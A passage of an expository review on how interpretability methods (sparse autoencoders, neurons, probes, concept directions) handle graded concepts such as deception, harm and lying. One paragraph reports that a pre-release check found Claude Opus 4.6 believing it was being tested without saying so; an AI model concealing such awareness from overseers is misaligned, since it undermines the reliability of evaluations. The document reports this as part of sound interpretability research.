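Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and their results suggest that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity isn't enough to fix it. They worked with small models, and SAE designs have changed since 2024. Costa and Tolooshams mention a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which is intended to reduce absorption. They also mention a 2026 analysis by Dorrell, who attributes both splitting and absorption to the way SAEs penalise activity.

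For a concept like deception, absorption could produce the opposite of what typicality predicts. Scam emails are a very clear case of deception, and they are common enough that a large dictionary may well have a latent for them. If that latent absorbs the general deception direction, the general latent will be off for scam emails and on for less typical cases. A zero on the general latent could then mean either that the text is honest or that it is a familiar kind of deception for which a more specific latent is active.

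### Latents on a curved surface

So far each property has been either present or absent. The severity of a harm varies continuously, and a model might arrange a quantity like that along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with such curves and surfaces, or manifolds. They start from a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

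$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{f}_i(m_i)$$

*S* is the short list of concepts present in the text, *m*ᵢ is the value that concept *i* takes, and **f**ᵢ maps that value to a point in activation space. For a sentence about the heat on a Tuesday, the equation would add a point on the temperature curve to a point on the circle of days. If every concept's manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the equation reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use it as a working assumption, without claiming that real networks follow it.

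Two different counts of dimensions matter here. One number is enough to say where you are on a circle, but the circle itself only fits in a flat plane, which has two dimensions. Call the second count *k*. An SAE captures a manifold if the same group of at most *k* latents can rebuild every point on it to within a small error. With more latents than that, the SAE can instead cover the manifold in patches, like tiles, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so:

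| Regime | Number of latents | Which are active at a given point | Example: days of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most *k* | The whole group, in varying proportions | Two latents that work like map coordinates |
| Shattering | Many more than *k* | One or a few, with little overlap between patches | A separate latent for each day |
| Dilution | Many more than *k* | Several, with heavy overlap between patches | Dozens of latents, with several for each day and many shared between days |

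They also prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and that *k* of the latents have directions that together span exactly that space. Let *μ* be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured by cosine similarity and ignoring its sign. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE's error on the manifold is at most *λ*, then those *k* latents can rebuild the manifold on their own, with an error of at most a constant times *λ*. In words, the SAE needs the right *k* directions, a good overall reconstruction, and no two directions that are too alike. The limit on overlap is 1/3 for a circle, where *k* is 2, and 1/7 when *k* is 4.

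The proof does not assume that the manifold is curved, so the result also applies to the four properties of lying, which fill a flat four-dimensional space. A dictionary of just the four property latents easily meets the condition. Adding the textbook latent violates it, because its overlap with each of the others is 0.5 and the limit is about 0.14. Capture is still possible when the condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time, and a trained SAE's encoder may do worse.

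To see which regime SAEs end up in, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They made six variants of each and placed the resulting 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once, and measured how well a small group of latents could rebuild each shape.

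The SAE captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, it had to share latents between unrelated shapes, and with more, it used many redundant latents for each shape. Four is surprisingly low, since each shape needs one to four dimensions and fully capturing four shapes would take about ten latents on average. Even the best SAEs may therefore have fallen short of ideal capture.

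The team then studied a real model, Llama 3.1 (8B). When they varied one thing at a time in simple sentences such as "They are 40 years old", the activations formed smooth shapes. Days of the week made a circle, years a helix and colours a curved bowl. These shapes have some effect on what the model does, since moving the activation step by step along the temperature curve gradually changed which word the model favoured, on a scale from "freezing" to "burning".

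They trained SAEs of five designs on this model, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed only those that captured more than 85% of the variation in the activations. None of the designs achieved compact capture. Adding latents to the group kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after the group had more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. Individual latents each covered one patch of a manifold. For calendar years, many latents were active only for years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

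The choice of SAE also affects which latents a researcher finds. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the latents of different SAEs when they compared directions or activity on random text. When they compared only activity on a particular manifold, each SAE's latents, taken together, gave very similar coordinates. If the same is true of harm, a researcher learns little about the model from finding a "serious injury" latent in one SAE and none in another. It would be better to compare how harms are arranged across a whole group of latents.

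### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE spreads a concept over dozens of latents, someone has to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each latent a value *s* of +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and models the probability of each overall pattern as

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

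*h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active in general. *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents *i* and *j*. It is positive if they tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they have no connection once we control for the other latents.

For example, a latent for invoices and a latent for passwords might often be active in the same texts because both topics come up in scam emails. A simple correlation would link them directly. In the Ising model, the connection can instead run through a latent for scams, with the direct link between the other two close to zero.

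Latents with strong links, whether positive or negative, go in the same group. For example, a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent belong together because they are seldom active at once. To test this, the team took the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five ways of measuring how related two latents are. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the chance that one latent is active given that the other is, separated the three concepts most cleanly. Ordinary correlation and similarity between the latents' directions both failed.

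They then ran the method on the latents of one SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a group they hadn't known about, which tracks how much error and imprecision there is in a scientific measurement. Political bias and scientific uncertainty are the most encouraging results for work on harm or deception, because neither is as simple as a temperature or a date. Still, these results come from a single SAE, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the pattern of links.

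Deception may also be too rare for the method to work well. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they will both be active on about one token in 100 million by chance. A researcher who never sees them together in ten million tokens has therefore learned almost nothing about whether they exclude each other. Detecting that a latent for flat lies and a latent for misleading truths belong to one group would take far more text, or text with an unusual amount of lying.

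### From temperature to deception

Bhalla and colleagues tested days, years, colours, temperature, political bias, age, geographical location, formality and sentence length. Most of these concepts vary along one or two smooth scales. Deception and harm combine properties of different kinds, so applying the results to them requires an inference.

Severity of harm is the part most likely to behave the same way, because it is a matter of degree. An SAE might have one latent for bruises and scratches, another for broken bones and another for fatal injuries. A researcher looking at these latents one at a time could easily conclude that the model sorts injuries into separate categories, even though the underlying activations vary smoothly from mild to severe.

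Whether a statement counts as a lie at all is less like temperature. If the four properties are all-or-nothing, the sixteen combinations are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, with no cases between them. The thief who denies a theft that everyone watched on video is at (1, 1, 0, 0) and Sally is at (0, 0, 1, 1). Halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which doesn't correspond to any statement, whereas halfway between 10 and 20 degrees is an ordinary temperature. An SAE could still learn separate latents for common combinations, as the sparsity calculation predicts, and this would look a lot like shattering. Finding several latents for lying is therefore not evidence that the model represents lying as a curved surface.

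The latents for years may be the closest thing in these experiments to a combination of properties, since a year's decade and its final digit are separate facts about it. But every year has both, and together they determine the year exactly, so there is no need to decide how many of the properties are enough.

The experiment would also be much harder to run for deception. The researchers could change the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and leave everything else alone. Making Sally's answer more deceptive means changing what she says, knows or wants, and each of those changes has its own effects on the activation.

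### What the label leaves out

This affects how far a researcher can trust a latent's name. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) named latents in a typical way. They ran 1.7 million sentences through a small model and, for each of 36,864 latents, collected the 16 passages where it was most active. GPT-5 mini then wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Their tool for exploring the dictionary arranges latents by how similar these descriptions are, so a latent's position depends entirely on its top 16 passages.

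For a graded concept, the top 16 examples are likely to be a biased sample. If a latent's activity rises with the number of properties present, its strongest activations will all be on textbook cases. A latent that is strongly active on scam emails and weakly active on answers like Sally's would get the label "scam emails", and a researcher searching for misleading truths would overlook it. The Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* was likewise far less specific to Arabic when it was barely active.

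Errors in the other direction, where the label covers cases that the latent misses, are harder to count. Tian, Tian and Hu found that few of the well-labelled latents missed many cases, but they modelled their test texts on the passages that activated each latent most, so they would have tested clear cases more than borderline ones.

Chanin and colleagues instead started from a concept defined independently of the SAE, the first letter of a token. No SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. In SAEs with few latents active at once, the letter latents tended to have few false alarms but many misses. The "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81, which means it found at least 68% of the tokens that start with S (68% if it made no false alarms). It therefore missed up to 32% of them, even though the concept has no borderline cases.

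Some latents may not have the kind of meaning that labels describe. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a label based on a latent's top passages describes where the latent is active but not what it does. They examined the SAE's weights to see which words each latent makes the model more likely to produce. By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models stood for a coherent set of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a latent that met the criteria changed the probability score of its associated word more than switching off a comparable latent that did not.

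The figure of a quarter depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. To pass their test, a latent's top ten words must be spelled alike, as "http", "HTTP" and "https" are. A good deception latent might promote "lie", "fraud", "trick" and "mislead", and fail only because those words are spelled differently. The test is therefore more useful for confirming narrow, word-like latents than for ruling out broad ones.

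### Neurons, groups and written descriptions

Bhalla and colleagues want to replace the single latent with a group. Another response in 2026 is to drop SAEs and return to the model's own neurons, the units in its layers that each output one number. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues for this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things, but Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures aren't arbitrary. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activity were counted separately, and another 7% had two related functions.

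Cammarata's explanation for the apparent mixtures is very close to family resemblance. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, as a tree branch does. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Only "diy" links "iy" to "do it yourself", just as BC links AB to CD in Rosch and Mervis's example. If neurons commonly develop like this, a single neuron could respond to a cluster of cases with no property common to all of them.

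The neurons' weak activity also looks graded. A neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Model size affects how finely neurons divide a concept, much as SAE size does for SAE features. In one set of image models, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. So using neurons instead of SAE features avoids distortions from SAE training, but it doesn't settle how finely a concept like deception should be divided.

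Other researchers have been sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Three weeks after that report, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They worked with a different Qwen model and found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given only a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The more strongly a neuron was active, the more the model depended on it and the more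 precisely the researchers could describe it.

This is good news for crisp concepts, but it doesn't settle the difficult cases of graded ones, because an answer like Sally's may well produce weak activity. Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could get much worse at handling misleading truths without the average changing noticeably. It is also easier to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text than to tell a misleading truth from an honest one.

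Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some of the largest research teams now put less emphasis on finding the right unit. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's team moving away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate actual misbehaviour and the concern that models do more and more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes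 in priorities don't show that latents are the wrong unit, and Anthropic's research updates for June 2026 still included a new type of SAE.

Anthropic has also developed a method that describes a whole activation in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. They used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

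Prose descriptions suit a graded concept in one respect, because they could separate the truth of an answer from the speaker's intent to mislead, which a single latent's activity can't do. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

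## What probes find when the labels are graded

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe needs labels, so somebody has to decide in advance whether Sally's story counts as a lie. A common solution is to ask several people and use the majority's answer, but the resulting label doesn't show how many of them disagreed.

### What a majority label discards

Suppose 100 people say whether fulfilling each of four requests would be harmful, and rate how severe and how likely the harm would be. The numbers are invented.

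| Request | Share who say "harmful" | Majority label | Severity (1–5) | Likelihood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips for sharpening a kitchen knife | 5% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A list of deadly garden plants | 55% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A convincing fake parking permit | 55% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A threatening letter to a neighbour | 95% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The last three requests all have the same majority label, although nearly everyone objects to the letter and barely half object to the permit. Using the share of people who object as the label restores that difference. But the plants and the permit still get the same label, even though people object to them for opposite reasons. Only the property ratings show that one harm is severe but unlikely and the other is likely but minor.

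Training a probe on shares takes only a small change to the usual method. For each request, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

$$L = -\big[\,p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the share of people who said yes, known as a soft label, and *q* is the probe's output. The probe computes *q* by passing a weighted sum of the activation through an S-shaped curve, so *q* is always between 0 and 1.

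For the list of plants, *p* is 0.55. The loss is 0.69 if the probe outputs 0.55 and 1.38 if it outputs 0.95, so training pulls the output towards 0.55. With the majority label, *p* becomes 1. The loss is then 0.60 for an output of 0.55 and 0.05 for an output of 0.95, so training pushes the probe towards certainty about a request that divides people almost evenly. AUROC may not reveal the problem, because an overconfident probe can still rank the requests correctly.

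Majority labels are also least reliable for borderline cases. If only five people judge the plants, and each has a 55% chance of saying yes, the majority will say no 41% of the time. For the letter, the majority would say no about 0.1% of the time. A share based on five people is noisy too, but one changed answer moves it by 20 percentage points, while it can flip a majority label from 1 to 0.

Property ratings keep the most information, but they require more questions per item and don't show how to combine the answers. A researcher can learn this by collecting both kinds of label and fitting a regression that predicts the shares from the ratings.

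### Probing for proto-roles

Thematic roles are a good test of how much the labels matter, because linguists have labelled the same sentences in several ways. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) used these different labels to study multilingual BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words. They trained linear probes on its activations for a verb and one of its arguments. Each probe predicted either a label from one of three databases or a rating of one proto-role property.

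On English sentences, the probes reached 96% accuracy for PropBank's 5 labels, 94% for VerbNet's 23 and 92% for FrameNet's 189. The labels also affected which layers the probes relied on. For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the same layers as a probe for grammar, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which carry information about individual words. A researcher who had used only one of these databases could easily have concluded that BERT represents roles in the layers that its probe relied on.

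Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate regression for each of the 11 proto-role properties, using the ratings from Reisinger and colleagues. The table gives each regression's mean squared error.

| Proto-Agent property | Error | Proto-Patient property | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was sentient | 0.47 | Was destroyed | 0.61 |
| Changed location | 0.66 | Was stationary | 0.77 |
| Was aware of the event | 0.79 | Changed possession | 0.83 |
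| Chose to be involved | 0.87 | Was created | 0.87 |
| Caused the event | 1.12 | Changed state | 1.24 |
| Existed as a physical object | 1.29 | | |

An error of 0.47 means a typical miss of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and an error of 1.29 means a typical miss of about 1.1 points. Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the properties can be extracted from BERT, contrary to earlier reports.

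The errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose 95% of arguments have a rating of 1 for "was destroyed" and the other 5% have a rating of 5. A probe that ignored the text and always gave the average rating, 1.2, would have an error of 0.76. The actual probe's error of 0.61 might therefore be only slightly better than ignoring the text. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings, or the share of the ratings' variation that the probe explains, would be more informative.

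It's also unclear whether the probes were detecting the properties themselves. For some properties, mostly Proto-Agent ones and being stationary, the probe relied on the same layers of the argument's activations as the grammar probe. These properties were also the most strongly associated with subjects in the data. A probe for volition could do fairly well by detecting subjects, since subjects usually have more volition. To rule this out, a researcher would need to test the probe on subjects without volition, such as the antibody that kills a cell.

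Proietti and colleagues also studied Dowty's properties in BERT (*Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, 2022), using a linear mapping from its verb representations to properties that people had rated. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because BERT is far smaller than current models.

### Who did what to whom

In natural text, it is easy to guess who did what to whom without using the grammar. If a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and kicking, the boy is almost certainly the kicker. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this problem by using sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. They tested BERT and three text generators (GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the largest of which has 8 billion parameters.

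The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". In all four models, the activations for these sentences were closer to those for versions that reversed the roles ("The author saved the lawyer") than to those for passive versions that kept them ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). People who rated the same sentences judged the passive versions more similar. So grammar affected the models' overall representations more than roles did, but the roles, like typicality, could still lie along a single direction that hardly affects overall similarity.

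The second experiment looked for such localised information. It used twelve ways of saying that one person gave something to another, such as "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A linear classifier used the difference between two sentences' activations to predict whether the giver was the same in both. The researchers tested it only on sentence types that were not in its training data. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer of GPT-2 did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to over 99% depending on the sentence types.

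They also tested BERT's attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on each of the others. A classifier using the best head reached 79% accuracy, and the result was almost the same however much the two sentences differed in grammar. In this head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the other person. For comparison, about 70% of human participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles. Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract thematic roles but that these roles influence their representations relatively weakly.

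The weak result for activations may partly reflect the test. Suppose a model has a perfect direction for this distinction, which scores +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same giver differ by 0, and two with different givers differ by +2 or −2, depending on which comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so a linear classifier could fail even though the model represents the roles perfectly. Denning and colleagues also tried giving the classifier both activations side by side, with similar or weaker results, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. The test can evidently be passed, since the attention heads did well on a side-by-side version of it. But training a probe to identify the giver would be a fairer test than training it to detect whether two sentences match.

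The choice of verb is another complication. Denning and colleagues treat the woman who receives the milk as the patient, but she would be a recipient in many role lists, including the one Kuznetsov and Gurevych describe. Denning and colleagues' classifier therefore separated givers from receivers, who may not be good examples of patients.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes a formula for how a model could keep track of who fills which slot in a sentence. If a model just added the vectors for its words, "The chef will see the actor" and "The actor will see the chef" would have the same activation. In the proposed formula, the model instead multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its slot, which gives a grid of numbers, and then adds up the grids. Suppose "chef" is (1, 0) and "actor" is (0, 1), and the slots for subject and object are also (1, 0) and (0,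 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column gives the subject and the second gives the object. The first column is (1, 0) in the first grid, so the chef is the subject, and (0, 1) in the second grid, so the actor is the subject. A probe for the subject needs only a weighted sum to recover that column.

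The formula explained over 60% of the variation in the activations of three recent generative language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers also used it to construct probes for the subject, verb and object without training them on those labels, and these probes largely matched the accuracy of ordinary trained ones. But the slots are grammatical, so "the actor" fills the same slot in "the actor sees the chef" and "the actor pushes the chef", although he is an experiencer in the first sentence and an agent in the second.

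Each word either fills a slot or doesn't, but the formula could be extended to proto-roles by replacing the slot vector with a mixture of property vectors, such as 0.9 × volition + 0.3 × movement. A probe for volition would then recover the participant's vector at 0.9 times its usual length.

### Predicting how people's answers divide

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used soft labels to study how plausible events are. They distinguished four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence doesn't describe an event.

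The researchers studied eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", and averaged the differences between the model's activations on them to get a direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from other datasets at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes much better.

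These directions came from the researchers' own category labels, which are all-or-nothing. To predict how people would answer, Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence along three of the directions: probable to improbable, improbable to impossible, and impossible to inconceivable. They then trained a regression on the three scores, with the shares of people who had chosen each category as soft labels. With several categories, the loss becomes

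$$L = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln q_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of people who chose category *k* and *q*ₖ is the predicted share. To predict the answers for a sentence, they trained the regression on all the other sentences in its dataset.

The human answers came from three earlier studies. In one, people chose among the four categories. In another, they said whether an event was possible, and in the third, whether a sentence was total nonsense. Across the datasets, the three directions generally predicted the answers better than sentence probability, random directions or the directions along which activations vary most. They also better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. The table gives some examples for the larger Gemma 2 model.

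| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the three directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The average error in these six examples is 8 percentage points with the directions and 37 with sentence probability. Lepori and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so the average across a whole dataset may differ.

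Directions learned from all-or-nothing labels placed the divisive sentences between the clear cases, which is encouraging for anyone who has labels only for clear cases. The soft labels were needed only to turn positions into percentages. One direction may not be enough, however. For the data with four categories, leaving out any of the three directions made the predictions significantly worse. Scores on the direction from probable to improbable correlated with how likely people thought the event was, while scores on the direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated with how easy the sentence was to imagine.

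However, people disagree about different things when they judge plausibility and when they judge lying. People have stayed awake for more than ten days, so the 47% who didn't call five days possible were wrong about a fact. In Sally's case, everyone knows what she said and why, but people still disagree about whether to call it a lie. So directions that predict uncertainty about facts may not predict disagreement about what counts as a lie.

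### A library of neighbouring concepts

The 1,036 directions from Scherbakov and colleagues also came from clear cases, since each story was written to show one side of a contrast. The researchers ran a separate check on product reviews, whose star ratings form a natural scale. They computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average activation of one-star reviews from that of five-star reviews. At every layer of the model, two-star and four-star reviews fell between the extremes in the right order. For an amount such as sentiment, a direction learned from the ends of the scale can therefore order the cases in between.

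In the library, the direction for warmth as opposed to coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the direction for empathy, 0.89 with emotional availability, and 0.85 with care. The similarities continue to fall gradually, with no gap to mark the edge of a group. But even the closest concepts have distinct directions. When the researchers computed each direction twice from separate stories, every concept was further from its nearest neighbour than the random variation between the two versions would explain.

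An algorithm for finding groups in networks still sorted the directions into between 25 and 30 families, depending on the settings. One family, which the researchers named "hiding & deflecting", includes corporate secrecy, avoiding oversight, cover-ups, denial and anonymity. In the model Qwen3, its members have an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.76 for a family about cooperation and compromise and about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. This looser family is relevant to the search for a single deception feature because it includes anonymity, which need not deceive anyone.

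Many of the directions also share a component that separates good from bad. This component accounts for about 23 to 25% of the variation across the library in each of the three model families tested. A direction for earning trust rather than breaking it has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the shared component. A high score for betrayal or dishonesty could therefore partly reflect that something bad is happening. A researcher could check for this by including harmless lies about birthday presents and honest confessions of terrible acts in the test set.

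Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% of contrasts to settle on a stable direction in every model. Part of the reason seems to be that truthful and lying characters use similar words, so the stories offer fewer shortcuts. A classifier that used only the words in the English stories had an AUROC of 0.83 for this contrast, compared with 0.99 for the typical contrast.

### Regions instead of directions

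All these methods represent a concept by one or more directions. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) instead allows a concept's examples to form several clusters. Its classifier scores a new activation by how close it is to labelled examples, so the boundary between positive and negative cases can curve.

The mismatch between assertion and belief, which no weighted sum of the two could pick out, shows how this works. With assertion as the first coordinate and belief as the second, lies are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and honest statements are at (1, 1) and (0, 0). A simple region method adds up a new point's closeness to the known lies and subtracts its closeness to the known honest statements, with closeness given by

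$$k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = e^{-\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y} \rVert^2}$$

where the exponent is minus the squared distance between the points. A lie at (1, 0) has a closeness of 1 to the known lie at the same point, 0.14 to the other lie, and 0.37 to each honest statement. Its score is 1 + 0.14 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 0.40. By the same calculation, an honest statement scores −0.40, so a threshold at zero classifies all four correctly.

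A nonlinear probe's extra flexibility makes its success harder to interpret. For example, if an activation contains only what a speaker asserts and what they believe, the probe can work out the mismatch itself. A linear probe couldn't do that, so its success would be better evidence that the model had computed the mismatch. The region a nonlinear probe finds also gives researchers no single direction to add or remove in a causal test.

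Another approach tests the shape of the region a concept occupies. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Tětková and colleagues describe two tests of this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. The first takes points on the straight line between two examples of a concept and checks whether a classifier assigns them to that concept. The second uses only real activations, because the model might never produce some of the points on that line. It links each activation to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two examples through these links, and measures what share of the activations along the path belong to the same concept.

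The two lies fail the straight-line test because the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is also halfway between the two honest statements. The rule that a lie needs at least two of four properties passes, because a single threshold along one direction always produces a convex region. With soft labels, a researcher could repeat the test at different cut-offs, such as stories that more than 50% of people call lies and then those that more than 90% do. If both regions are convex and the second is well inside the first, the concept has a core of clear cases with less clear ones around it.

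### A model may not use what a probe finds

A probe can show that information is available, but the model may ignore it or use it wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this using the lens model, a framework from psychology in which a judge sees cues and gives each one a weight. A doctor, for example, might notice every symptom and still misdiagnose a patient by giving too much weight to a fever. Laubrock treats a language model as a judge that first encodes the cues in a text and then weights them to produce an answer.

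Laubrock tested how well six models with publicly available weights could distinguish German texts written by humans from those written by AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For newspaper articles, the typical probe's sensitivity was equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.97. But when asked directly, the post-trained version of Qwen3 had an equivalent AUROC of only 0.24, down from 0.40 before post-training, which means it tended to lean more toward the answer "AI" for human articles than for AI articles.

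In short chat messages, most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs. The models encoded useful cues but weighted them in the wrong direction. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes on all three kinds of text in the study, which makes the probes' success less impressive.

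No single direction worked for all the texts either. Laubrock's probes trained on newspaper articles, when applied to chat messages, tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training data had a similar effect on its answers, which improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed for chats. For a cluster concept, training on correct labels from one kind of case can therefore produce a weighting that fails on another.

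Post-training can also improve a model's answers. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could detect truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly before post-training and well after it. Laubrock also swapped activations between versions of the same model to see where the difference arose. Swapping middle-layer activations at the authorship text changed little. Swapping those at the words after it, including the question, transferred most or all of the difference, so a probe on the text alone would have missed this change.

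The same gap could arise with Sally's story. Suppose a model encodes all four properties of lying but gives weight only to falsehood and disbelief when someone asks whether she lied. Her story would then score 0, and the model would answer no. A probe trained on people's answers might give all four properties equal weight and score her story 2, but those weights would describe the people who supplied the labels. To find the model's own weights, a researcher could collect its answers to many such stories and fit a regression that predicts those answers from the property ratings. The researcher could then fit the same regression to people's answers and compare the two sets of weights.

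## Deception

Linguists began collecting the human data for that comparison more than forty years ago. Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of the elements, and asked people whether the main character had lied.

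Participants answered "lied", "did not lie" or "can't say", and then said how sure they were that other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it wasn't a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "can't say". These scores are hard to read as degrees of lying, because a 5 comes from someone who thinks the character lied but doubts that others would agree. That person is guessing that others would disagree, rather than judging the statement to be partly a lie.

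*「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on the Japanese blog hellog, quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion at length. They report that the story with all three elements scored by far the highest and the story with none by far the lowest. The eight stories form 28 pairs, and in 19 of these one story has every element of the other plus at least one more. In each of the 19, most participants gave the story with more elements the higher score, and 18 of the results were significant at the 1% level.

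A lattice like Grimm's can rank only those 19 pairs. Ranking the rest requires knowing how much each element matters. Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in two elements and concluded that the speaker's belief matters most, followed by the intent to deceive and then actual falsity.

### The weights depend on the language

Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the experiment with lightly adapted stories and analysed the answers of 102 Indonesian speakers.

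| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has eaten a cake denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest praises a dismal party out of politeness | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| A boy off to play video games says only that he is going past a shop, not knowing that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
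| A girl fakes illness to avoid a test and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman who has just seen her ex-boyfriend says only that he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
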